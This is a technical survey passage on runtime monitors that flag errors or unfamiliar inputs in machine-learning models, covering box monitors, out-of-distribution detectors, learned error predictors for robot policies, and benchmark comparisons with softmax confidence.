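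In a worked example by Henzinger and colleagues, one class has five training inputs. Across these inputs, the first neuron's value ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second's from 0.27 to 0.39. The monitor accepts values inside the box formed by these ranges, such as (0.02, 0.35), and rejects values outside it, such as (0.30, 0.35). It also accepts (0.04, 0.39), although no training input had high values for both neurons. To reduce the empty space inside boxes, they divide each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. Checking a box takes only two comparisons per neuron, and the monitor never rejects an input that helped define the boxes. However, it accepts an input from a new class if the input's values fall inside a box for the class that the network predicts.

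Training images that the network misclassifies can enlarge the boxes that a box monitor uses. A network used by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Across their tests, leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75 to 77 percent, with little effect on how many of its alarms were real.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records only whether each neuron is on or off. Its monitor accepts a new pattern if it differs from one recorded for the same class in no more than a chosen number of positions. If the only recorded pattern for four neurons were 1011, a monitor with a tolerance of one would accept 1001 but not 0001. Storing several levels for each neuron would give a finer record, but *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that the number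 of differing positions would then no longer have a clear physical meaning.

### How many alarms are real?

Most alarms can be false when unfamiliar inputs are rare, just as when errors are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them.
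- 9,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 percent, are correct. That share would rise to 68 percent if 10 percent of inputs were unfamiliar, and fall to 2 percent if only 0.1 percent were. The 5 percent false-alarm rate follows from the usual practice of accepting 95 percent of familiar inputs. At that setting, a camera taking 30 images a second would produce about 90 false alarms a minute if every image were familiar.

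Making the monitor more tolerant of new patterns makes each alarm more likely to be real, but the monitor misses more errors. Cheng and colleagues tested their monitor on handwritten digits, counting an alarm as real if the network had misclassified the image. Their percentages imply about 119 errors per 10,000 images. With no tolerance for new patterns, the monitor would raise about 766 alarms and catch 82 of the errors. With a tolerance of two positions, it would raise about 60 alarms, nearly a third of them real, but catch only 19 errors.

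The 95 percent catch rate is also harder to establish than the 5 percent false-alarm rate. Engineers can measure false alarms on familiar data, but they have no representative sample of unfamiliar data. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) therefore finds no reasonable way to justify an absolute catch rate for such detectors. The paper contrasts these detectors with simple checks whose effect engineers can estimate. Suppose a system has been tested only for use in Germany, leaving the country accounts for half of all out-of-scope use, and a position check detects this 99 percent of the time. The check then catches at least 49.5 percent of out-of-scope use.

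### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Switching should depend on whether the primary model is wrong, and an input's unfamiliarity is only indirect evidence of that. Guérin and colleagues demonstrate this with a CIFAR-10 network. The network correctly classified a photograph of a cat even after they had increased the brightness fourfold, so rejecting the image as out-of-distribution (OOD) would have discarded a right answer. It also misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog from the ordinary test set, which a perfect OOD detector would have accepted.

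Engineers must also choose which inputs count as unfamiliar. The network's accuracy fell from 94 percent on the original photographs to 80 percent at double brightness, 55 percent at triple and 38 percent at quadruple. If engineers count double brightness as out-of-distribution (OOD), a perfect detector discards about four right answers for every wrong one. If they don't, it lets through all the additional errors caused by doubling the brightness. Asking people to label the unfamiliar images doesn't settle where the boundary should be, because images that are hard for people may be easy for a network, and vice versa.

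Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector with two network designs on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Even when the unfamiliar images came from new classes, so that every answer about them was wrong, the detector missed more than 7 percent of all errors in most cases. It missed more when the images had altered appearance or contained adversarial attacks, small changes made deliberately to cause errors.

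The result would be worse where unfamiliar inputs are rare. If the 100 unfamiliar inputs among the earlier 10,000 all show new classes, the model gets all 100 wrong. If it is 93.7 percent accurate on the rest, as this network was on its ordinary test set, it makes about 624 more errors. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the 100 errors on unfamiliar inputs, or about 14 percent of the total.

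Dario and colleagues reserve the term OOD monitor for methods that examine only the input and related data, and classify energy, feature-distance and box methods as out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors. An OMS monitor may raise an alarm because the input is unfamiliar or because the model has processed an ordinary input poorly, and the alarm alone is not enough to tell which.

### When to reject an unfamiliar input anyway

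Rejecting an unfamiliar input can still be right if nobody has tested the model on inputs of that kind. For example, engineers who have no labelled images of snow cannot estimate the probability of error in snow, and they need that estimate to apply Chow's rule. The model may well be correct in snow, but they have no evidence that it is.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, assumes as a precaution that a model will handle an out-of-distribution (OOD) input wrongly unless something intercepts it. Developers who identify a kind of OOD input and decide not to detect it have to justify that decision.

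This is compatible with judging monitors by the errors they catch, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. They had correct labels for the brightened photographs, so they could measure the network's accuracy on them. Where such labels exist, the measured error rate is a better basis for a decision than unfamiliarity. Precaution applies where there are no such labels, though its drawbacks depend on the fallback. Precaution does not help with errors on familiar inputs, which made up 624 of the 724 errors in the example above.

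## Can a second model learn to predict the first one's errors?

A detector of unfamiliar inputs misses the errors that the primary model makes on familiar ones. A more direct approach is to collect the primary model's errors and train a second model, the monitor, to recognise the inputs that cause them.

### How to train an error predictor

The recipe has four steps:

1. Run the primary model on labelled data that it did not train on.
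2. Mark each output right or wrong, or grade its quality if the task allows degrees of error.
3. Train a second model to predict the mark from the input, the primary model's internal values (its activations) or its output.
4. Choose a threshold using more labelled data.

It is better to train the second model on errors the first makes on new data, because a network makes unusually few errors on its own training data. The CIFAR-10 network that Guérin and colleagues used was wrong on 0.25 percent of its training images but about 6.3 percent of its test images. At those rates, the second model would have about 25 errors to learn from in ten thousand training images, compared with about 630 in ten thousand new ones.

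*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys error predictors that use different sources of evidence. Some use only the camera image. Others use an object detector's internal features to predict whether its accuracy on that image will fall below a set level. One, by Schubert and colleagues, uses the detector's final bounding boxes to estimate how well each overlaps a real object.

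Spotting a model's errors can be easier than doing its task. For example, a monitor can learn that a pedestrian detector often fails in low sun without being able to find pedestrians.

Engineers could also use the collected errors to improve the primary model. Hawke and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, found false detections by a robot's pedestrian detector and retrained the detector before the robot's next trip through the same place. Labelled data is limited, so engineers have to divide it between improving the model and monitoring it. Retraining also changes which errors the model makes, so a monitor that learned from the old errors needs new data.

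### Early systems, 2014 to 2021

ALERT, which Zhang and colleagues presented in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (2014), computed general-purpose features of an image and used them to predict how accurate a vision system would be on it. It didn't use the vision system's internal workings, so the same method worked for several tasks. Rahman and colleagues report that it predicted failures in outlining objects, estimating the layout of a room and recognising scenes. Zhang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of images the system answered, much like a risk–coverage curve.

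Daftry and colleagues applied the idea to small drones in 2016 and called it introspective perception. Their monitor took the camera image and the optical flow, which records how each part of the image moves between frames. A neural network extracted features from both, and a simple classifier used them to predict whether the drone would fail to navigate safely. Saxena and colleagues used a similar monitor on a quadrotor, which also acted to avoid the predicted failure.

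In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière and colleagues (2019) trained ConfidNet to predict the true-class probability instead of a right-or-wrong mark. This more detailed target is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Suppose a classifier gives "taxiway" 0.70, "runway" 0.20 and "road" 0.10, and the image shows a runway. The softmax score is 0.70, which looks fairly confident, but the true-class probability is 0.20.

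With K classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 means the answer is right, because no other class can score higher. A value below 1/K means the answer is wrong, because some other class must score above 1/K. Between these limits, the answer may be right or wrong.

Nobody knows the correct label during operation, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability from the classifier's internal features. Training minimises the average squared difference

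(1/N) Σᵢ (ĉ(xᵢ) − P(yᵢ | xᵢ))²,

where ĉ(xᵢ) is ConfidNet's estimate for example i and P(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label yᵢ. The classifier's weights stay fixed, so adding the monitor does not change its answers. At first the two networks share their early layers. ConfidNet later gets its own version of those layers, which can then adapt to the new task.

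According to Rahman and colleagues, the estimate predicted failures better than the softmax score, both in classifying images and in labelling them pixel by pixel. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) describes using the estimate with a threshold, as in selective prediction, and reports that a deeper ConfidNet did no better.

In 2020 Stocco and colleagues introduced SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving software that they tested in a simulator. It used an autoencoder trained on normal driving, not on errors, and raised an alarm when the autoencoder's reconstruction error rose. They reported that it predicted 77 percent of misbehaviours, such as leaving the road, up to six seconds ahead.

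SelfChecker, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2021, checks a classifier's answer against the values in its internal layers. For each of several layers, it finds the class whose training examples produced the most similar values. If these classes conflict with the final answer, SelfChecker raises an alarm and can propose a replacement, though the replacement comes from the same network and so is not independent of the original answer. In tests on image classifiers, it flagged about 61 percent of wrong answers and 2 percent of right ones. At those rates, if a model classified 900 of 1,000 images correctly, SelfChecker would catch 61 of the 100 errors and raise 18 false alarms.

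### Monitors that learn from robots' failures

Several recent monitors are designed for robot policies, models that turn camera images and the robot's position into movements. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, carry out some of it and then plan again from new input. The monitor usually has to predict whether a whole attempt will fail, for example by leaving a cube on the table. One label therefore covers hundreds of images, most of which may look normal.

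*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for vision-language-action models, which are policies that follow written instructions across many tasks. These models succeed 80 to 90 percent of the time on tasks they have trained on, but only 30 to 60 percent of the time on new ones. The monitor feeds the values in the policy's last layer into a network of one or two layers, trained on successful and failed attempts. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

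In simulation, failed attempts at different tasks often produced similar internal values, so a monitor trained on some tasks might work on others. To test this, Gu and colleagues left some tasks out of training. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, the better version of SAFE had an AUROC of 0.78 on the omitted tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. One of the simulators ended an attempt as soon as it succeeded, so failed attempts always lasted longest and a monitor that only counted time would have scored perfectly. Gu and colleagues therefore scored all attempts at a task after the same number of steps.

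Results were much weaker on a real robot arm. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks and left three of them out of training. No monitor they tested had an AUROC above 0.64 on those three. They suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

### Monitoring without failures

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor called FIPER only on successful attempts, with 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real-world task. The monitor checks for two warning signs of failure.

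One way to predict errors is to detect unfamiliar situations. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers for observations from successful attempts. Their outputs tend to differ on observations unlike those in training.

FIPER also measures uncertainty about what to do. It samples many action chunks for the same observation and computes their entropy, or how widely they scatter. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two tight groups of movements that are far apart but equally sound. Such movements have high variance but fairly low entropy.

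FIPER sums each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals pass their thresholds. A policy can often work in an unfamiliar scene, and its actions may scatter briefly during a successful attempt.

Römer and colleagues assessed FIPER by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed attempts that a monitor flags and the share of successful attempts that it does not flag. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across five tasks, FIPER averaged 0.78, ranging from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing a chair.

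FIPER caught 91 percent of failures but also flagged 35 percent of successful attempts, a high false-alarm rate that the average does not show. With a stricter type of threshold, it caught 72 percent of failures and flagged 16 percent of successes, which gave the same balanced accuracy. When either warning sign alone could raise an alarm, FIPER with the first threshold caught every failure but flagged 95 percent of successes.

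Conformal prediction can limit the false-alarm rate on successful attempts, but this guarantee does not cover the type of threshold that gave the main result. Römer and colleagues also needed failed attempts to choose the type of threshold and the number of recent steps, because they picked the ones that worked best across the five test tasks.

### ReAP: present failure and planned action

A robot can look fine just before a bad movement, so *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two monitors, one for what has already happened and one for what the next action will cause.

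The detector scores the current camera images. It learns from successful and failed attempts. The target is 0 for every image in a successful attempt. In a failed attempt of T images, the target for image t, counting from 0, is t/(T − 1), so it rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This avoids labelling early, normal-looking images as failures, and nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong.

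The predictor uses the policy's proposed action chunk and the detector's internal summary of the scene to estimate what that summary will be after the robot has carried out the planned movements, usually ten steps later. The last part of the detector then scores this predicted summary as if it came from a real image. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current score or the predicted one passes its threshold.

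In simulation, the predictor and the detector each caught some failures that the other missed. Of 75 failed attempts by a policy called OpenVLA, both flagged 41, the predictor alone flagged 17, the detector alone flagged 4, and neither flagged 13. With a policy called π₀, the detector caught nine failures that the predictor missed, and the predictor caught four that the detector missed. Accepting an alarm from either one also adds false alarms. If each flags 10 percent of successful attempts, together they can flag up to 20 percent. With OpenVLA, the combination flagged 21 of 75 successful attempts.

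The table shows balanced accuracy on three tasks with a real two-armed robot.

| Task | Policy's success rate | ReAP | SAFE | FIPER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fold cloth | 60% | 0.713 | 0.688 | 0.513 |
| Stack plates | 75% | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.759 |
| Pick cubes | 50% | 0.800 | 0.681 | 0.800 |

Each task had only 40 test attempts, so small differences, such as the one between ReAP and SAFE on the plates, mean little. For this comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained SAFE on ReAP's rising target instead of its usual right-or-wrong labels. In simulation with OpenVLA, this made SAFE's alarms earlier but cut its balanced accuracy from 0.797 to 0.687. With its usual labels, SAFE would have beaten ReAP's 0.770, but its alarms would have come near the end of each attempt, leaving little time to switch.

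ReAP is fast enough to run alongside the policy. The detector takes 9.7 milliseconds and does not have to wait for the policy. The policy takes 67.1 milliseconds to plan an action chunk, and the predictor adds 14.1. FIPER and the policy together take 224.7 milliseconds because FIPER samples many action chunks.

In these tests, the researchers only recorded the alarms, and the robot carried on regardless. The results therefore measure how well ReAP recognises failures, but not whether stopping or switching at the alarm would have saved the task.

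### Are there enough errors to learn from?

The main objection to learned error predictors is that good models make few errors to learn from. If a runway detector is wrong on one image in 1,000, engineers need about 100,000 labelled images to collect 100 errors. Römer and colleagues point out that robot failures can also be dangerous to produce on purpose.

The tests of ReAP hardly address the problem of rare failures, because the policies failed on 20 to 52 percent of attempts. For the cube task, the monitor trained on only 40 attempts, which would include about 20 failures at the policy's usual rate. If the policy failed once in 1,000 attempts, 40 attempts would probably include none.

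Held-out data reveals errors that training data hides, but it cannot supply more errors than the model makes. A more detailed target lets the monitor learn more from each example. ConfidNet's target is the probability the model gave to the correct class, so right answers at 0.55 and 0.99 have different targets, although a simple right-or-wrong label would treat them the same. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that this more detailed target improved failure detection when very few errors were available.

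Engineers can also create errors artificially to train the second model. Guardian, a 2025 vision-language model described by Liu and colleagues, learned to detect robot failures from automatically generated examples. A simulator can produce thousands of failures without damaging any equipment. Simulated failures help only if they resemble real ones, and Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how well failure detectors transfer from simulation to real robots.

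The monitor can also be trained on a related task with plenty of examples. In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023) checked a person detector with a second model that finds heads, hands, legs and other body parts. A hand outside every person box suggests that the first model has missed someone. The second model is trained on labelled body parts, so it doesn't need a record of the first model's errors, though the researchers used labelled errors to decide how much the boxes should overlap.

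In one test on 11,691 photographs, the primary model missed at least one person in 3,885 of them. The body-part monitor flagged 1,698 of those photographs, while a second, standard person detector flagged 373. About 77 percent of the body-part monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 87 percent for the standard detector. The body-part monitor was worse at finding boxes drawn where there was no person, flagging 304 of the 1,478 photographs with such errors, compared with 545 for the standard detector. Checking for body parts is therefore most useful when missing a person is the main danger.

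Some systems could collect labelled errors as they run. LLNL, a US national laboratory, is beginning to use a monitor called PAGER in physics simulations where a learned model replaces part of the calculation. PAGER estimates the risk of failure by combining the model's uncertainty with a measure of how poorly a prediction fits the training data. If it detects a failure, the simulation can run the original physics code for that time step. Each run of the code would also give a reference value for checking the learned model, which is seldom available for a camera on a moving vehicle.

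### Do old errors help to predict new ones?

Even a large collection of errors may not include the kinds that occur in new conditions. A monitor trained only on a runway detector's errors in haze has no examples of the detector's errors in snow.

The robot tests confirm that performance drops on new tasks. When Liu and colleagues left three simulated tasks out of ReAP's training, its balanced accuracy on them was 0.677, compared with 0.770 when it trained on every task. They had set its thresholds using successful attempts at the new tasks, which engineers would not have for a completely new task. Gu and colleagues set SAFE's thresholds on familiar tasks, and in three of five test settings it raised more false alarms on new tasks than its conformal limit allowed.

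Changing the primary model can also weaken a monitor. ReAP's balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 0.770 to 0.676 when it was trained on π₀'s attempts instead of OpenVLA's. Its accuracy on π₀ fell less, from 0.865 to 0.818, when it was trained on OpenVLA's attempts.

Predicting the effects of an action might help a monitor catch new errors. A robot may make an unfamiliar movement that leads to a familiar bad result, such as a tipped mug, which the monitor could recognise. There is some evidence that ReAP's predictor uses the planned action. When Liu and colleagues gave it actions from a different attempt at the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665.

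However, forecasting further ahead made little difference. With π₀, the predictor's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.826 and 0.837 whether it forecast one step ahead or thirty. Much of the benefit may therefore come from information about the policy's chosen action, more than from a long forecast. The predictor also relies on the detector to classify the predicted result, and the detector learned to recognize failures from past attempts. If a new error leads to a result unlike any of those failures, ReAP may miss it even when the prediction is accurate.

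Learned error predictors are best suited to models that fail fairly often under conditions that recur. For a very accurate model, or one moving to new conditions, engineers need fresh labelled examples to find out whether the predictor still works.

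## Which monitors catch the most errors in comparative tests?

ConfidNet, the energy score and many other monitors beat a network's own softmax score in the papers that introduced them. Those papers used different models, images and metrics, so their results are hard to compare. In two benchmarks from 2022 that ran many scores through the same tests, no score consistently beat softmax.

### Softmax against newer scores

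*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 confidence scores from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other. The scores included softmax, ConfidNet, the Mahalanobis distance and several based on dropout. For the dropout scores, the network runs 50 times with different neurons switched off at random, and the score is calculated from the average or the spread of the results.

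The benchmark used six image collections, including small photographs, wildlife-camera pictures and images of tissue samples. Some test images resembled the training data. Others were digitally corrupted, showed an unseen variety of a known class (such as a new kind of ape), or belonged to a new class.

Jaeger and colleagues ranked the scores by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. The table gives the AURC in percent for one network design, a vision transformer, on tests based on CIFAR-100.

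| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Digitally corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes (CIFAR-10) | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes (TinyImageNet) | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| New classes (house numbers) | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The Mahalanobis distance did better on only two of the three sets with new classes. Outside the new-class tests, softmax or its average over dropout runs had the best score, or close to it, across most of the benchmark. ConfidNet's results varied widely. With a convolutional network, an older design, its AURC on ordinary wildlife pictures was 14.3 percent, worse than softmax's 6.2 percent. On ordinary tissue samples, it did better than softmax, at 0.5 percent against 1.0 percent.

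*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine scores on six sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, retina photographs and breast ultrasound scans. It looked for errors on ordinary inputs, not unfamiliar ones. No score consistently beat softmax, and the result was the same for the six scores also tested with two other network designs. TrustScore, which compares an image's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class, worked well on some sets but did much worse than softmax on pneumonia X-rays and kidney cells.

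The scores still had some value, with AUROCs above 0.75 on every set. But even when Bernhardt and colleagues let each monitor reject 20 percent of correct outputs, it missed a very high share of errors on most sets.

Rounding can make softmax look worse than it is. A very confident network produces scores so close to 1 that a computer stores many of them as exactly 1, so the monitor can't rank them. Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding affected 82 percent of a vision transformer's outputs on CIFAR-10 at the standard 32-bit precision. Calculating the same scores at 64-bit precision raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95.

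### Better monitor or better model?

The two benchmarks used different metrics because only one was meant to give a monitor credit for making the primary model more accurate. Some monitoring methods, such as ensembles, change the model. In tests by Bernhardt and colleagues, ensembles of three networks raised accuracy on kidney cells from 66.3 to 68.2 percent, but across the six sets they did not consistently separate errors from correct outputs better than softmax did.

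Such an ensemble would get a better AURC from its accuracy alone, since a model with fewer errors has a lower selective risk. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore preferred the AUROC, which measures only the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues preferred the AURC because every error that gets through harms the user, whether the model should have avoided it or the monitor should have caught it. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the better AUROC, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and gave the lower AURC, 6.7 percent against ConfidNet's 7.3.

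The AUROC is the right metric for engineers adding a monitor to a model they can't change, but the AURC is more useful for choosing a model and monitor together.

### Why one confident error can change the ranking

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) aims to correct a flaw in the AURC, which gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and only the one with the highest confidence is wrong. The selective risk is 100 percent when the system accepts only that output, 50 percent when it accepts the top two, and so on. Because the AURC averages this risk over all coverage levels, the error adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking would.

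Their alternative, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the number of missed errors by the number of all inputs instead of accepted ones. The most confident error then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. For a model with accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

If the model is 90 percent accurate and the monitor's AUROC is 0.9, the AUGRC is 1.4 percent, which means that missed errors make up 1.4 percent of all inputs when averaged over all coverage levels. Random scoring would give 5 percent and a perfect ranking would give 0.5 percent. The AUGRC always improves when either the accuracy or the AUROC improves and the other stays the same, which is not true of the AURC.

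Traub and colleagues reran the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, and the new metric changed the three best scores on five of the six data sets. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with the better AURC had lower accuracy and a lower AUROC. The other method made 446 errors, and a few made with very high confidence inflated its AURC. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so mistakes in the test data can worsen a monitor's AURC.

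The correction makes the exact order of scores in the earlier benchmark less certain. It does not affect the medical benchmark, which used AUROC and reached a similar conclusion about softmax.

### A fixed budget of false alarms

An average over all thresholds can hide poor performance at the threshold that engineers will use. Many papers therefore also report the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95 percent. The meaning of this false-positive rate depends on which outputs each paper defines as positive.

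The false-positive rate at a 95 percent true-positive rate (FPR95) measures different things depending on whether errors or correct outputs count as positive. If errors are positive, it is the share of correct outputs that the monitor rejects when its threshold is strict enough to catch 95 percent of errors. Monitors then score well if they catch even hard-to-detect errors without rejecting many correct outputs. If correct outputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of errors that the monitor misses when it accepts 95 percent of correct outputs. Monitors then score well if they catch many errors at that fixed false-alarm rate.

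### Why better OOD detection can worsen error detection

A switch should reject both familiar inputs that the primary model gets wrong and unfamiliar inputs from classes that model never learned. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is designed to separate all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones, so its OOD results improve when it gives a misclassified familiar image a high score, similar to that of a correctly classified one. That high score makes the error harder for a switch to catch.

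Xia and Bouganis (2022) compared monitors in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They trained a network on 200 classes of ImageNet photographs, on which it had an error rate of 19 percent, and tested it with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Each monitor's threshold accepted 95 percent of correct outputs. The energy score let through fewer unfamiliar images than softmax did, but it missed many more errors on familiar ones.

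| | Softmax | Energy | SIRC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors on familiar images missed | 52.1% | 69.8% | 52.1% |
| Unfamiliar images accepted | 43.3% | 35.3% | 35.0% |
| Wrong outputs accepted per 1,000 inputs, if 100 are unfamiliar | 132 | 155 | 124 |

The last row applies their percentages to an invented mix of 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images. The network makes about 171 errors on the familiar images, of which softmax misses 89 and energy 119. Energy accepts eight fewer unfamiliar images than softmax, which does not make up for the 30 extra errors it misses. At these rates, energy would be the better choice only if unfamiliar images made up more than about 30 percent of the total.

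The size of the trade-off depends on the type of unfamiliar image. ViM, an OOD score that combines energy with a measure of unusual features, accepted 0.3 percent of random-noise images, compared with 57 percent for softmax. But it accepted 80 percent of images from classes closely related to the training classes, compared with 60 percent for softmax. It also missed 78 percent of errors on familiar images.

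SIRC, the method that Xia and Bouganis proposed, keeps the softmax ranking for ordinary inputs and lowers the score only when a second measure is unusually low. One version is

C = −(1 − s) · (1 + e^−(z+3)),

where s is the softmax score and z is the number of standard deviations by which the second measure lies above its average on familiar images. For an image with s = 0.95 and an average second measure (z = 0), C is −0.05. If the second measure is five standard deviations below average, C falls to −0.42, the value an otherwise ordinary image would get with a softmax score of 0.60.

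In the table's version of SIRC, the second measure is how far an image's features depart from the main patterns in the training data. This version accepted about as few unfamiliar images as energy did and missed no more errors than softmax did. When the second measure did not help on a set of images, SIRC performed much like softmax.

### Two scores with separate thresholds

A monitor can check two scores separately instead of merging them into one. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accepted an output only if its softmax score and a separate OOD score each passed a threshold. They tested this on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar images and counted every accepted unfamiliar image as an error.

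The table gives their version of the AURC in percent, first for softmax alone and then for softmax combined with the best second score they tried. "Similar" images come from new classes that resemble the training classes.

| Primary model and training data | Similar unfamiliar images | Dissimilar unfamiliar images |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 20.2 → 19.6 | 36.8 → 31.3 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 24.1 → 22.6 | 9.8 → 7.7 |
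| DINOv3, ImageNet | 16.8 → 14.6 | 4.8 → 3.9 |

The second score reduced the AURC by 15 to 21 percent when the unfamiliar images were dissimilar, and by 3 to 13 percent when they were similar. Li and colleagues call the benefit on similar images marginal, though it was substantial for DINOv3, the most accurate of the three models.

These figures are optimistic because the metric uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images at each coverage level. Adding a second score can never make the result worse, since a lenient enough threshold has no effect. The table also shows whichever second score did best on each set, and engineers would not know in advance which one that would be.

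In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds beforehand, using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images, and then tested the monitor on handwritten digits. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted outputs that are correct with the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. On a scale of 0 to 100, softmax alone scored 24.4, the OOD score alone 24.9 and the two together 26.0. The best possible thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9, a larger improvement than adding the second score produced.

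Improving the primary model can help as much as adding a monitor. A better training method raised the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy from 77.3 to 81.7 percent. With softmax alone, the improved model's AURC fell to 17.3 percent for similar unfamiliar images, below the original model's 19.6 percent with the best second score. For dissimilar images it fell to 31.4 percent, almost the same as the original model's AURC with the best second score.

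### Three kinds of monitor on runway images

The classification benchmarks leave out monitors that check operating conditions, and few of these benchmarks involve finding an object in an image. Dario and colleagues compared an ODD, an OOD and an OMS monitor on a runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the training data. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew any wrong box.

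The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the OOD monitor checked simple image properties such as brightness, and the OMS monitor, a box monitor, checked values inside the network.

Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on about 20 percent of the images, a residual hazard of 0.202. In the table, the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are shares of all 2,212 images. The last two columns are calculated from these three values.

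| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 80% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 81% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 65% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72% | 17.6% |
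| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 73% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59% | 17.7% |

Each of the three monitors alone caught about a fifth of the errors, but the OMS monitor rejected fewer than half as many correct outputs as either of the others. Together, they caught 48 percent of the errors and rejected 39 percent of the correct outputs.

The residual hazard makes the combination of three monitors look better than it is. It fell by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105, mostly because the system answered on far fewer images. Among the images it accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 percent. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have produced an average safety gain of 0.082, close to the three monitors' 0.097. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two made the system reject another 13 percent of the images without lowering the error rate among those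 that remained.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains. The monitors do catch different errors, but three monitors that caught errors independently, at the same individual rates, would have a combined gain of about 0.102. The result therefore does not show that each monitor specialises in a different kind of error.

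Safety gain can also be misleading, because a monitor that rejects everything gets the highest possible value. A second experiment added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the test images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82 percent of images, and the OOD monitor had a safety gain of 0.816 and no residual hazard, but it rejected every image. It also rejected nearly every image under the lightest noise, although the detector was right on 68 percent of them. The problem shows only in the availability cost, which was 0.679 in that case.

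The OMS monitor failed in the opposite way. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 6 percent of the errors and rejected 46 percent of the correct outputs, so an accepted output was more likely to be wrong than a rejected one. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the values behind each box, and a detector that misses the runway may not draw a box.

The study tested one simple monitor of each kind, and better ones might perform better. The detector had already discarded boxes with a confidence score below 0.695, and the study did not test a stricter threshold as a rival monitor, so the results don't show whether the three monitors are better than the detector's own score. The error rate also doesn't account for the purpose of some rejections, because an aircraft outside its permitted landing cone should not rely on the detector even if the box is right. Dario and colleagues nevertheless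 conclude that the monitors reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

### How much does a test without missed errors prove?

Even a monitor that catches every error in a test may miss some in use. Suppose it misses a share p of all errors. The probability that it catches n independent errors in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, engineers set this probability to 5 percent:

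(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

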